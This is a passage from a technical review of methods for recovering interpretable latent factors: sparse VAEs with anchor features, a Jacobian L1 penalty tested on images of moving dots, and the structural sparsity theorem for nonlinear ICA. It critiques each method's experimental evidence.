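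| Goalkeeper | | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Midfielder | 1 | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Senator | 0.6 | 0.6 | | 1 | 0.8 |
| Ballot | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | | 0.8 |
| Campaign | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | |

To test whether a word is an anchor, we compare the largest entry in its row with the largest entry in the row of each word under which it occurs. The word is an anchor if they are all equal. The row for "goalkeeper" peaks at 1, under "midfielder", and the row for "midfielder" also peaks at 1, so "goalkeeper" is an anchor. The row for "campaign" peaks at 0.8, but the rows for the other four words peak at 1, so "campaign" is not an anchor. Bing and colleagues proved that in their linear model, with suitably scaled loadings, this rule identifies exactly the anchors. It also groups them by factor, which reveals the number of factors.

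Each factor needs two anchors. If the example left out "midfielder" and "ballot", all three remaining rows would peak at 0.8, and "campaign" would pass the test. A word's covariance with itself can't replace a second anchor because it includes noise of unknown size.

The theorem also limits how strongly the factors can be correlated, requiring each factor's variance to exceed its covariance with every other factor. Moran and colleagues give the example of a newspaper in which every article about sport also discusses politics, and vice versa. Every entry in the table would then be 1, and the covariances could not be used to separate the two topics.

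The argument is only approximate for a nonlinear decoder. The proof replaces the decoder with a linear approximation around the factors' average values and assumes that anchors covary most with each other. Moran and colleagues show that this assumption holds for a wide network with random, independent weights, but a trained network may behave differently.

Moran and colleagues expected that applying the rule to a finite sample would need laborious tuning to decide which covariances were close enough to count as equal, so they rely on the sparse VAE's prior to find a sparse W instead. The theorem therefore guarantees that unlimited data would determine the factors, but not that training will find them.

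### Recovery on simulated data

The first test uses the seven-variable function from the introduction, with 1,000 examples and two factors whose correlation is 0.6. Moran and colleagues allowed each model five factors. The sparse VAE set three columns of W to zero and recovered both true factors. An ordinary VAE recovered the second factor fairly well but not the first.

The 2021 theorem does not cover this example, because the two candidate anchors for each factor do not respond identically. Their responses are only proportional: z₁ and 2z₁ for the first factor, and 4z₂ and 5z₂ for the second. The sparse VAE can evidently succeed even when the theorem's conditions are not met.

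The team then varied the correlation between the factors from 0 to 0.8, with 25 data sets at each level, and measured DCI disentanglement. The sparse VAE scored higher than the ordinary VAE at every level. Its scores stayed steady up to a correlation of 0.4 and then declined. Weakening the prior almost to nothing (λ₀ = λ₁ = 0.001) lowered them only slightly, and the learned W still tended to be somewhat sparse. Having a mask at all may matter more than how strongly the prior pushes it towards zero.

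One of the comparison methods, variational sparse coding (VSC), encourages a sparse code instead of sparse dependence. It did worse than the ordinary VAE, probably because the true factors were active in every example. This illustrates how different the two kinds of sparsity are, although the data had been built to suit only sparse dependence.

### Text, films and brain cells

The real data were the 500 most common words in roughly 10,000 abstracts of computer science papers (PeerRead), the ratings that 100,000 viewers gave to 300 films (MovieLens), and the activity of 558 genes in 3,005 cells from the mouse cortex. Film ratings were coded as 1 if they were at least four and 0 otherwise.

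Besides VSC and the ordinary VAE, the comparison included the β-VAE, which encourages independent factors more strongly; the OI-VAE, which has sparse connections between factors and groups of variables; and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), a linear model that allows no negative numbers. For text and films, the table shows the negative log-likelihood of held-out data, where lower is better. For cells, it shows the accuracy of a regression that predicts cell type from the learned factors.

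| Method | Films | Text | Cell type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse VAE | 170.9 | 245.0 | 0.95 |
| VAE | 175.9 | 252.6 | 0.94 |
| β-VAE | 178.2 | 254.5 | |
| VSC | 192.2 | 252.9 | 0.89 |
| OI-VAE | 212.1 | 260.6 | 0.80 |
| NMF | 198.6 | 267.2 | 0.91 |

The mask improved prediction on text and films and did not worsen it on cells, where the lead over the ordinary VAE is smaller than the variation between data splits. These results do not show whether the models recovered the true factors, because a model with rotated factors can predict held-out data just as well. The cell-type test has the same weakness, since its regression uses a weighted sum of all the factors and can compensate for any linear mixing. The identifiability theorem does not apply to the text and film models, because it assumes Gaussian noise and the team trained those models with a softmax loss.

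Another experiment tested whether the sparse VAE performs better when the correlations between factors change after training. The team fitted a standard topic model with 20 topics to the abstracts and generated new data from it. In the training data, ten of the topics were noisy copies of the other ten, while the test data kept the original topics. The sparse VAE predicted the test data best at all three levels of shift between training and test data. Its lead over the ordinary VAE was 2.2, 3.1 and 2.2, from the smallest shift to the largest, so there is no sign that sparsity helped more as the shift grew. Although the true factors were available, the paper reports only how well the models predicted the data.

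To see whether the factors meant anything, the team listed the films or words with the largest weights in a column of W. They show three factors for each data set:

| Largest weights | The team's description |
|---|---|
| *The Fifth Element*, *Alien*, *Gattaca*, *Aliens* | Science fiction |
| *A Bug's Life*, *Monsters, Inc.*, *Toy Story 2* and *3* | Animated children's films |
| Three *Star Wars* films, an *Indiana Jones* film | Blockbuster science fiction of the 1980s |
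| task, policy, planning, heuristic, decision | Reinforcement learning |
| information, feature, complex, sparse, probability | Information theory |
| given, network, method, bayesian, neural | Neural networks |

The film factors are convincing, at least for these four titles. The word factors are less convincing, because "feature", "complex" and "sparse" could appear in many kinds of paper, and "given" and "method" in nearly any.

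Only Moran and colleagues judged the lists, and they knew which method had produced them. They did not ask anyone to predict what changing a factor would do, though later work on other models has used human subjects. The film model had 30 factors and the text model had 20, and Moran and colleagues do not explain how they chose the three they display.

NMF also produced readable factors, including one with *Alien*, *Terminator* and *Blade Runner* and another with *Shrek* and *Finding Nemo*, though it put *Toy Story* with *Star Wars*. Moran and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the sparse VAE keeps the readability of NMF while predicting better. That is a reasonable reading, but readable lists are weak evidence for the sparse VAE in particular, since NMF is a simpler linear method and produces them too.

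Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, later separated two questions that such lists tend to merge. The first is whether anyone can interpret a factor at all, which is easier when we know which observed variables it affects. The second is whether the factor corresponds to a meaningful concept. They point out that "meaningful" has no formal definition and depends on context, so researchers often need outside information, such as labels, to decide.

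### Factors shared between studies

*Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (Moran and Krishnan, 2026) extends the model to several studies that measure the same variables, such as gene activity in patients with different diseases. Each study's mask has some columns shared by all the studies and some specific to that study.

Their proof is stronger than the one from 2021. Two anchors now need only have proportional responses, such as z₁ and 2z₁, although each response must always increase or always decrease. The factors can have almost any distribution, whereas the earlier proof assumed they were Gaussian, and the new proof doesn't use a linear approximation. It also shows that the number of factors and the positions of the zeros in W can be determined from unlimited data.

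The new test for anchors compares whole rows of the correlation matrix instead of their largest entries. If one variable's expected value is always c times another's, its covariance with any third variable is also c times as large. The two rows are then proportional outside the pair's own columns. In the news example, "goalkeeper" and "midfielder" both have 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 in the other three columns.

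It is largely an assumption that only anchors have proportional rows, and the seven-variable example violates it. With Gaussian factors of mean zero, 3z₁² and 7z₁z₂ are uncorrelated with the other five variables, so the remaining entries in their rows are all zero and the test can't distinguish them from two anchors for a third factor. Neither theorem therefore covers this example, on which the sparse VAE did so well.

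Having several studies creates a new ambiguity, because a model could leave the shared columns empty and repeat the shared factors in each study's own columns. Moran and Krishnan resolve this by defining a factor as shared if the same footprint occurs in every study. Under this definition, a process active in five of six diseases would count as specific to each of the five.

Gene activity is measured in counts of RNA molecules, which vary too much for Gaussian noise to describe well. For such data, the model uses a negative binomial distribution whose mean is the decoder's output multiplied by the library size, the total count for that sample. Library size affects every gene, so if it were one of the factors, no gene could be an anchor for any other factor. The theorem for counts assumes that library sizes are known, but the algorithm estimates them. Moran and Krishnan leave resolving this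 mismatch to future work.

They simulated 30 RNA data sets with 5,000 genes each and compared their model with multiGroupVI, a VAE that has shared and group-specific factors but no sparse mask. The sparse model had a mean DCI disentanglement of 0.80, against 0.56 for multiGroupVI. The two models scored almost the same, 0.98 and 0.97 out of 1, on the coarser task of ranking genes by whether any shared factor affects them. One would expect this pattern if sparsity mainly helps to separate individual factors. In a simpler simulation with Gaussian noise, the worst of 30 runs copied a shared group of variables into every study's own columns, which is the ambiguity the definition is meant to remove.

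The real data came from the blood platelets of 1,463 people, of whom 437 were healthy and the rest had cardiovascular disease, multiple sclerosis or cancer. For each factor, Moran and Krishnan selected the genes with weights above 0.5 in absolute value. They tested whether genes from any process in the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue of gene functions, appeared in this set more often than expected by chance.

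After correction for multiple testing, 96% of the shared factors were significant for at least one process. These included blood clotting, inflammation and the immune response, all plausible for platelets. Of the disease-specific factors, 56% were significant, including multiple sclerosis factors that involve interferon signalling and the response to viruses. Moran and Krishnan attribute the lower figure to small gene sets, but only 10 of the 60 sets had fewer than five genes, too few to account for all the factors that were not significant.

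Comparing gene sets with an outside catalogue is a better test than having researchers read their own lists, but it checks only whether the genes in a set belong together. A factor that merged two real processes would probably pass for both, and the paper gives no pass rates for a competing method on the same data. Bing and colleagues had already found that their linear method tended to group genes with the same Gene Ontology annotations.

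### Where anchors are plausible

The case for anchors is strongest in text, where researchers have used them longest. *Learning Topic Models* (2012) gives "soccer" as a possible anchor for sport. An article containing the word is almost certainly about sport, though most articles about sport need not contain it. Anchors can help with interpretation as well as recovery. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) uses estimated anchor words to choose labels for topics, and words like "gunshot" and "Nasdaq" would make topics about crime and finance easy to name.

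Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama (2015), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions and a Provably Efficient Algorithm*, argue that anchor words are almost inevitable when the vocabulary is large and the topics are few. If each topic's word probabilities are random draws from a Dirichlet distribution, a common assumption in topic models, the chance that every topic has an approximate anchor word tends to 1 as the vocabulary grows. Their example has 14,943 words and about 100 topics.

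*Learning Topic Models* (2021) argues that the condition can easily fail because real topics are correlated and share keywords. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2012) report an experiment that supports this objection in *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees*. They generated documents from topics learned on real text, and their anchor-based method recovered those topics with some error. Adding an artificial anchor word to each topic removed most of the error.

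The sparse VAE's text experiment looks like a hard case by this standard because it kept only the 500 most common words, which topics are most likely to share. The 2021 theorem also requires two matching anchors per factor, whereas methods for topic models can work with one because word probabilities are never negative.

Some analysts require the fitted topics to have anchors without assuming that the text itself has them, as in *Testing Hypotheses of Covariate Effects on Topics of Discourse* (2025). This makes the topics well defined, but the analysts then don't claim to have recovered the topics that generated the documents.

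The anchor assumption seems doubtful for films. Few films appeal to a single taste, and some viewers like most of what they watch. A factor for that tendency would affect every film and leave the genres without anchors. Genes are in between, since the model can handle library size separately but many genes take part in several processes. Moran and Aragam note that anchors are a special case of a weaker condition, that the set of features one factor affects never lies entirely inside another factor's set. Data without anchors may still satisfy this condition.

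Moran and colleagues recommend the sparse VAE only for tabular data, not for images. The mask links each variable to the same factors in every example, but a given pixel has no consistent meaning from one image to the next because objects move.

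## A sparsity penalty on images of moving dots

Rhodes and Lee (2021) adapted sparse dependence to images in *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L1 Regularization*. They replaced the fixed mask with an L1 penalty on the decoder's Jacobian, computed separately at each image. Their model, the JL1-VAE, favours factors that each change few pixels of the current image. On images of three moving dots, it separated the dots within small regions of the data but had no detectable advantage when measured across the whole data set.

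### Why an ordinary VAE prefers some rotations

The factors a VAE learns tend to line up with the directions that principal component analysis would choose, which are perpendicular and capture as much variance as possible. This happens even though the VAE's assumption of Gaussian factors doesn't favor any particular rotation of them. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traces the alignment to a simplification in the encoder. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every factor, and training adds noise of that variance before decoding. The simplification is that this noise is uncorrelated across factors. It breaks the symmetry between rotations, because rotating noise with unequal variances makes it correlated.

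If cₖ is column k of the Jacobian and σₖ² is the noise variance of factor k, the noise adds roughly Σₖ σₖ²‖cₖ‖² to the squared reconstruction error. Another part of the objective penalizes small variances, which in effect fixes their product. The added error is then lowest when the factors with the longest columns get the least noise. This minimum depends on the product of the column lengths, which is smallest when the columns are perpendicular.

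Rolínek and colleagues give the example of a decoder with the columns (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1). The error from noise is 50σ₁² + 3σ₂², which is at least 24.5 if σ₁σ₂ = 1. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees changes the error to 30.5σ₁² + 22.5σ₂², which is at least 52.4 under the same constraint, so training strongly favours the original axes.

Perpendicular columns determine the rotation only if their lengths differ. Two perpendicular columns of equal length stay perpendicular and equal under any rotation, so the VAE favors no particular one. To test this, Rolínek and colleagues embedded a flat rectangle of points in three dimensions and trained a β-VAE to recover the two sides. They scored how much better the best learned factor predicted each side than the second-best. The mean score was 0.98 when one side was 1.5 times as long as the other, 0.76 at a ratio of 1.2, and 0.51 for a square,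 where different runs learned visibly different rotations.

Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, similarly showed, by approximating the VAE objective, that the noise acts as a penalty on the squared entries of the Jacobian, with more weight on the noisier factors. They also pointed out that the rotation in the impossibility proof of Locatello and colleagues normally changes this objective. The theorem still holds, because the rotation that optimizes the objective need not be the true one.

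### Breaking the tie with an L1 penalty

Images of several similar objects produce exactly this tie. In an invented example, two identical dots, A and B, can each move sideways, and only the pixels at their edges change. Positive numbers mean that a pixel gets darker:

| Pixel | A moves right | B moves right | First rotated factor | Second rotated factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left edge of A | −1 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
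| Right edge of A | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Left edge of B | 0 | −1 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Right edge of B | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The first rotated factor moves both dots to the right, and the second moves them in opposite directions. Both are easy to describe, but each mixes two true factors. The squared entries add up to 2 in every column, and the two columns in each pair are perpendicular, so training an ordinary VAE doesn't favor either pair.

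An L1 penalty sums absolute values instead of squares. The total is 4 for the true factors and 5.66 for the rotated ones. In general, if two factors affect separate sets of pixels, rotating them by an angle θ multiplies the total by |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is smallest when the rotated axes line up with the true ones.

Rhodes and Lee add this penalty to the β-VAE. For each image x, training minimises

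loss(x) = E[ −log p(x|z) + γ‖J(z)‖₁ ] + β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I) )

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's noisy estimate of the factors, and E is an average over values of z drawn from it. The first term measures how badly the decoder reconstructs the image. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries, weighted by γ. The last is the β-VAE's usual penalty on factors that deviate from a standard Gaussian. It also limits how much the model can reduce the second term just by stretching the factors, which shrinks every entry of the Jacobian. With γ = 0, the model is an ordinary β-VAE.

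To estimate the Jacobian, the algorithm draws one z for each image, decodes it, and then decodes it again after nudging one factor by a small amount ε:

column k ≈ ( g(z + εeₖ) − g(z) ) / ε

where g is the decoder and eₖ is a step of length 1 along factor k. If the nudge is 0.01 and a pixel goes from 0.30 to 0.32, its entry is 2. The estimate consists of ordinary decoder outputs, so the usual gradient methods can train through it. Ten factors require eleven decodings per image instead of one. Training took about two and a half hours, compared with 45 minutes for the β-VAE.

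The penalty encourages a sparse Jacobian, not a sparse code or sparse network weights. Rhodes and Lee note that a product of sparse weight matrices need not be sparse, and that a network with dense weights can have a sparse Jacobian if its nonlinear units switch off.

Rhodes and Lee did not prove that their method recovers the true factors. Matthes and colleagues later offered their own theorems to justify it. One theorem assumes that, at every point, the true factors give a Jacobian with fewer nonzero entries than any mixture of them would. This does not fully match the method, because the theorem uses the number of nonzero entries, while the L1 penalty sums their absolute values. Matthes and colleagues consider it intractable to minimise the number directly.

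### The three-dots experiment

The main test used 64 × 64 pixel greyscale images, each showing three identical black dots on a white background. The six true factors were the dots' horizontal and vertical positions. Each factor took one of 64 values independently of the others, and the dots could overlap. Rhodes and Lee drew 500,000 training images from the about 69 billion possible combinations. They chose the data partly because they expected β-VAEs to fail on it, since by symmetry the dots should have Jacobian columns of equal length.

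They trained ten JL1-VAEs and ten β-VAEs from different random seeds. Every model had ten learned factors and β = 4, and the JL1-VAEs had γ = 0.1. Larger values of γ could make training collapse, so they chose a value just large enough to start harming reconstruction. They raised β and γ gradually from zero over the first third of training, which also helped prevent collapse.

Two standard scores measured disentanglement. The mutual information gap (MIG) compares the two learned factors that carry the most information about each true factor. The difference between the two amounts is divided by the true factor's entropy, then averaged over the true factors. A high MIG means that each true factor has one learned factor that captures it much better than any other does. Modularity is high if each learned factor carries information about only one true factor.

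Rhodes and Lee also made local versions of both scores. They picked a random arrangement of the dots and drew 10,000 images in which every coordinate lay within a radius ρ of its value in that arrangement, where ρ is a fraction of the coordinate's full range. They computed each score on these images alone, then averaged it over 20 such neighbourhoods. At ρ = 0.1, each dot can move by at most a tenth of the range in any of the four directions, and at ρ = 1 the neighbourhood is the whole data set.

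At ρ = 0.1, the JL1-VAE scored significantly higher than the β-VAE on both measures (p < 0.001). The advantage shrank as the radius grew, and at ρ = 1 the two did not differ significantly (p > 0.05). With ten models of each kind, the comparison could have missed a small global advantage, but there was none close to the size of the local one.

The JL1-VAE also beat all six baselines from the library of Locatello and colleagues on the local score at ρ = 0.1, again with p < 0.001 and ten models each. The baselines used default or mid-range settings, so some might have done better with tuning. A more informative control replaced the L1 penalty with a penalty on the Jacobian's squared entries. It scored about the same as the β-VAE at every strength tested, as expected if the L1 penalty helps by breaking the rotational tie rather than by shrinking the Jacobian.

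### Why the gain was only local

In any one picture, moving a dot slightly changes only the pixels around its edge. If the three dots are apart, these sets of pixels don't overlap, and the penalty can distinguish the dots. But each dot can go anywhere in the picture, so over the whole data set all three dots affect every pixel and the sets are identical.

The penalty is also computed separately for each image. Suppose one learned factor moves the first dot when that dot is in the left half of the image and the second dot otherwise. Except near the switch, the Jacobian at each image is as sparse as it would be if the factor always moved the same dot. Rhodes and Lee therefore did not expect the penalty to keep each factor paired with the same dot across all images. A factor that switches dots would be hard to interpret, because someone who learned what it did in one image would make wrong predictions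 about another.

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) define the two properties formally in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*. For one-dimensional factors, a model is locally disentangled if, near each point, every learned factor depends on exactly one true factor. It is globally disentangled if each learned factor is a function of a single true factor that stays the same everywhere.

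Local disentanglement may not be global when the possible combinations of true factors form separate regions, because the pairing of learned and true factors may change from one region to the next. It can also fail to be global within a single region, depending on the region's shape. In a U-shaped region, for example, a learned factor could track height on a different scale in each arm, so its value would also depend on which arm the point is in. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) gives a condition on the shape of the region that rules out such cases.

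Neither problem arises with the three dots, whose positions vary independently over their whole range. A more likely cause is that the dots are identical. Exchanging the first and second dots leaves the picture unchanged, so an encoder has no way to distinguish them. Across the whole data set, any learned factor therefore carries exactly as much information about the first dot's horizontal position as about the second's or the third's, and no method could get a perfect global modularity score on these data. In a small neighbourhood the problem mostly disappears, because the dots usually stay in different parts of the picture.

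The global comparison is therefore a poor test of whether the penalty could produce global disentanglement. Matthes and colleagues show how much the scoring can matter, using images of two balls that differ only in position and colour, where each ball can be any colour from green to red. Their decoder produces one image per ball and adds the two together. Before scoring, they relabelled the balls in each image to match the encoder's ordering as closely as possible, and the model scored 99.6 out of 100.

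Their encoder's output still had to jump at some point. If two identical balls trade places without touching, the final image is the same as the first, so the encoder must give both the same output. A factor that followed one ball smoothly throughout would end with a different value. The decoder doesn't have to jump, and the reconstructed images showed no sign of the encoder's jump.

This result does not imply that the JL1-VAE would do as well after relabelling, because an additive decoder is a stronger restriction than the JL1-VAE's penalty. It divides the factors into one block per ball in advance and keeps the blocks separate at every position. Lachapelle and colleagues also tested additive decoders on two moving balls, using a global score with a maximum of 100. When the balls moved only vertically, the additive decoder scored 91.5 and an unrestricted one 70.6. When they moved in both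 directions, the scores were 92.2 and 53.9. The two-dimensional data excluded images of one ball passing in front of another, because additive decoders cannot represent them.

### Robot arms and natural images

Rhodes and Lee also trained models on photographs of a real robot arm holding a blue cube. Each training image tiled four random photographs in a two-by-two grid, so it contained four arms in independent positions. In the example they show, the columns of the JL1-VAE's Jacobian separate the arms better than the β-VAE's do.

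The robot arm images could have provided a fairer global test, because each arm stays in its own quarter of the image and so affects a different set of pixels across the whole data set. But the paper reports disentanglement scores only for the dots, and its evidence for the robot arms comes from inspecting the Jacobian.

The third data set consisted of 16 × 16 patches of natural photographs. A β-VAE learned factors that mostly changed the whole patch, much like principal components. The JL1-VAE's factors changed smaller areas and looked more like the components found by independent component analysis. Nobody knows the true factors of a natural image, so this test can't show whether either model recovered them. Localised changes may be easier to describe, but the penalty encourages them, and the paper includes no test in which people interpreted the factors.

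### Factors that share pixels

The penalty should add little when all the factors act on the same part of the image. Rhodes and Lee give the example of photographs of a single robot arm, where the main factors move the same object within the same patch. Two joints of one arm could easily share more than half of the pixels they affect, which is too much overlap for Matthes and colleagues' guarantee to apply. Changes in overall lighting are another bad case because they affect every pixel.

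The two coordinates of a single dot could also be mixed together, since horizontal and vertical movements change nearly the same pixels around its edge. For a perfectly round dot, a small step in any direction produces the same total change in the image, apart from the effects of the pixel grid. The L1 penalty therefore doesn't favor horizontal and vertical axes over a pair of diagonals. It can separate one dot from another, but each coordinate counts as a separate factor in the scores, so a model could isolate all three dots and still fall short of a perfect local score.

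Overlap can also make training harder, even when the true factors give the sparsest Jacobian. Matthes and colleagues tested a related penalty, which discourages different groups of factors from affecting the same output, on synthetic data with overlaps of 0, 5, 20 and 50%. The penalty worked reliably when the overlap was small, but training got stuck in poor solutions more often as the overlap grew.

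## The structural sparsity theorem for nonlinear mixtures

The sparse VAE needs anchor features to guarantee recovery, and Rhodes and Lee proposed their Jacobian penalty without a proof. In 2022, Zheng and colleagues published a theorem that requires neither anchors nor labels. If the connections between factors and observed variables follow a suitable pattern, the sparsest model that fits the data recovers every factor, even when the mixing function is nonlinear. The pattern is less restrictive than the word "sparse" suggests, but the theorem relies on a technical assumption that can fail in simple cases.

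### The assumptions

The theorem concerns noiseless data x = f(z) with independent factors and exactly as many observed variables as factors. It makes four further assumptions:

- Smoothness: f is invertible, and both f and its inverse are smooth.
- Varied derivatives: the derivatives of f change enough from point to point, and a learned model cannot hide a true dependence by cancelling it everywhere.
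- Minimal support: the Jacobian of the learned decoder has no more nonzero entries than the Jacobian of f. An entry counts as nonzero if the factor affects the variable at any point.
- Structural sparsity: for each factor, there is a set of observed variables whose only shared factor is that one.

The theorem then guarantees element-wise recovery. If f also preserves volume and the factors are Gaussian, each learned factor is a linear function of its true factor, so ordinary correlation can confirm perfect recovery.

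Zheng and colleagues illustrate parts of their argument with a film crew that records wild animals in a safari park. Suppose that three microphones pick up three animals in this invented pattern:

| | Lion | Elephant | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone 1 | × | × | |
| Microphone 2 | | × | × |
| Microphone 3 | × | | × |

Microphones 1 and 3 share only the lion, 1 and 2 share only the elephant, and 2 and 3 share only the zebra. Structural sparsity therefore holds even though no microphone is an anchor.

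Structural sparsity holds exactly when no factor's footprint lies inside another's. If all the microphones that pick up the lion also pick up another animal, that animal's footprint contains the lion's, and the condition fails. Moran and Aragam describe structural sparsity as weaker than requiring anchors.

With two animals and two microphones, the condition rules out mixing, because each microphone has to pick up only one animal, a different one for each. With three of each, the only mixed pattern it allows is the one in the table, up to reordering. But with ten of each, every microphone could pick up nine animals, each missing a different one. The Jacobian would then have 90 nonzero entries out of 100, yet no footprint would lie inside another. A single animal that reaches every microphone breaks the condition, because its footprint contains all the others.

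### The proof

Both the true and the learned model produce the same observations, so the chain rule gives

Ĵ = J T

where J is the true Jacobian and Ĵ is the learned one. The transfer matrix T contains the derivatives of the true factors with respect to the learned factors. The aim is to show that T has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column.

The proof first uses varied derivatives. Suppose that the row of J for microphone 1 is (1, 2, 0) at one point and (1, 3, 0) at another. Their difference is (0, 1, 0), which isolates the elephant, and multiplying it by T gives the elephant's row of T. Each of the original rows, multiplied by T, has nonzero entries only for the learned factors that microphone 1 depends on, so the same is true of the elephant's row. So if a microphone picks up an animal, it must also depend on every learned factor that affects that animal.

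This argument assumes T is the same at both points, but T can vary between them. The varied-derivatives assumption therefore also requires one fixed matrix, with zeros in the same places as T, for which the products stay within the learned footprints.

T is invertible, so its determinant is not zero. The determinant is a sum of products, each of which takes one entry from every row and every column, so at least one product contains no zeros. That product pairs each true factor with a different learned factor. By the previous step, any variable that depends on a true factor also depends on its learned partner, so the learned Jacobian contains a relabelled copy of all the true nonzero entries. Minimal support rules out extra nonzero entries, so the two patterns match exactly after relabelling.

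Structural sparsity completes the proof. Suppose that the elephant's learned partner also moves the lion. Microphone 3 picks up the lion, so it must depend on this partner. But it does not pick up the elephant, so the matching patterns imply that it cannot depend on the partner, which is a contradiction. For every pair of animals, some microphone picks up the first and not the second, so no learned factor can move two animals.

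### A mixed solution that is just as sparse

The proof never uses the independence of the factors. Without independence, a model could treat each microphone's reading as a separate factor, which takes only three nonzero entries instead of six. The varied-derivatives assumption has to rule out this solution.

It also has to exclude a solution whose factors are independent. Darmois's construction from the introduction builds the first factor from microphone 1 alone, the second from microphones 1 and 2, and the third from all three. Reproducing the recordings takes one of these factors for microphone 1, two for microphone 2 and three for microphone 3, which makes six nonzero entries, the same number as for the true factors. But the first factor depends only on microphone 1, so it mixes the lion and the elephant.

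If the distributions are smooth, this solution satisfies every assumption except varied derivatives, so that assumption must fail, however nonlinear the microphones are. Microphone 1 depends on only one learned factor. If the assumption held, the lion's and elephant's rows of the fixed matrix T could therefore be nonzero only in that factor's column. Those two rows would be linearly dependent, which is impossible because T is invertible.

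Zheng and colleagues describe this assumption as excluding special parameter values and expect it to hold almost always when there is enough data. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) makes a similar assumption and compares it to faithfulness because it rules out dependences that cancel in every sample. This is a fair description of the requirement that derivatives vary, but the requirement for a fixed matrix is stronger. It depends on the learned model as well as on f, so nobody can verify it from the true connections alone.

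With n factors, Darmois's construction uses at most n(n + 1)/2 nonzero entries. For ten factors that is 55, far fewer than the 90 in the dense example, so searching for the sparsest independent factors would not recover the true ones. Structural sparsity therefore doesn't guarantee that the sparsest solution is the right one. The same limit of 55 applies to linear models, where at least 45 of 100 loadings had to be zero.

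### Simulations and the inverse Jacobian

To test the theorem, Zheng and colleagues trained a General Incompressible-flow Network (GIN), an invertible neural network that preserves volume. They trained it to maximise the likelihood of the data minus an L1 penalty on a Jacobian. Each synthetic data set had 10,000 examples with independent Gaussian factors. For the structurally sparse data, a separate small network generated each observed variable from only the factors it was supposed to depend on. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds.

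They compared the structurally sparse data with three other kinds: data from a mixing function with uncorrelated Jacobian columns, data from one whose Jacobian determinant splits into one term per factor, and a baseline with neither property. The mean correlation coefficient was highest on average for the structurally sparse data. As the number of factors grew, it stayed stable for those data but fell for the baseline.

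These comparisons change the data as well as the assumptions, so they do not isolate the penalty's effect. According to the paper, the structurally sparse data also met the other constraints, so it is hard to attribute their higher scores to structural sparsity alone.

There is also a mismatch between the theorem and the training method. Minimal support concerns the forward Jacobian, that of the decoder. The experiments penalise the Jacobian of the inverse function, which shows how each learned factor responds to each observed variable. A sparse map can have a dense inverse. If each microphone simply adds up the two signals that reach it, the two Jacobians are

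J = [1 1 0; 0 1 1; 1 0 1]

J⁻¹ = ½ · [1 −1 1; 1 1 −1; −1 1 1]

Isolating the lion requires adding microphones 1 and 3, subtracting microphone 2 and halving the result. The Jacobian of the true mixing therefore has six nonzero entries, but that of its inverse has nine. Darmois's construction has six in both directions, so it is as sparse as the true mixing on the theorem's criterion and sparser when the inverse is penalised.

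The experiments replace the count with a sum of absolute values, but this does not help here. If the factors are Gaussian with variance 1, the sum for the inverse is 4.5 for the true factors and 3.4 for the mixed ones, so the penalty favours the mixed factors. It does so even with the forward Jacobian, where the sums are 6 and 5.6. This example is linear and so violates the varied-derivatives assumption, but it shows that the penalty in the experiments can favour different factors from those in the theorem.

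### Triangles judged by eye

The image test used 25,000 pictures of a single triangle, each 32 × 32 pixels. The triangle's rotation, width, height and grey level varied independently. After training GIN with the sparsity penalty, Zheng and colleagues changed one learned factor at a time, from two standard deviations below its mean to two above. They judged "visually" that four of the factors corresponded to the triangle's four varying properties.

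The pictures are encouraging for interpretability, because viewers can see roughly what each factor does. They are weaker evidence of recovery, because a small amount of mixing would be hard to see and the team did not report how strongly the learned factors correlated with the four quantities it had sampled.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the result shows their conditions may hold in practice, but this is doubtful because the images violate two of them. Structural sparsity fails because changing the grey level affects every pixel that a triangle can cover, including all the pixels affected by rotation, width and height. The theorem also requires equal numbers of observed variables and factors, whereas the images have 1,024 observed variables and only four factors. The theorem therefore does not explain why the network recovered the factors, if it did.

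### When the connections are dense

Zheng and colleagues give two examples where they expect their assumption to fail. In the first, the film crew gathers its microphones in a narrow part of the park, so each one picks up almost all the animals. In the second, sunlight casts shadows, and many nearly parallel rays influence the angle of each shadow. If every ray is a factor, the connections are dense even though the mechanism is simple. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) likewise considers Jacobian sparsity reasonable for some data, such as images made of separate objects, but not for others.

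Zheng and colleagues' own examples suggest that a factor can affect every observation and still be easy to interpret, although they also remark that fully connected cases may matter less in practice because they lack interpretability. The direction of the sun, a single factor that can replace all the parallel rays, affects every shadow and is easy to understand. The grey level of a triangle affects every pixel inside it, and the team named it without trouble. An elephant loud enough to reach every microphone might be the easiest animal to identify. In the timed quiz from the section on factor analysis, speed and care affected all three measures, and both have obvious meanings.

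These factors are easy to describe because their effects follow a simple rule. The remark is more plausible for a factor that changes thousands of genes in thousands of unrelated ways, which may have no short description. The number of connections therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether people can interpret a factor, and the paper did not test whether they could. Recovery also doesn't always require few connections. The guarantee in *DSReg* (2026) requires only that no two factors have the same footprint, so the footprints can be almost fully dense.

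### More observed variables than factors

Real data usually have many more observed variables than factors. For such data, Zheng and colleagues (2022) could rule out only one class of mixed solutions, the Gaussian rotations from the impossibility proof of Locatello and colleagues. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) extended the full theorem to this case. The mixing function no longer has to reach every possible combination of observed values, but different factor values must still produce different observations, and the columns of the Jacobian must be linearly independent. The theorem still requires varied derivatives, minimal support and structural sparsity.

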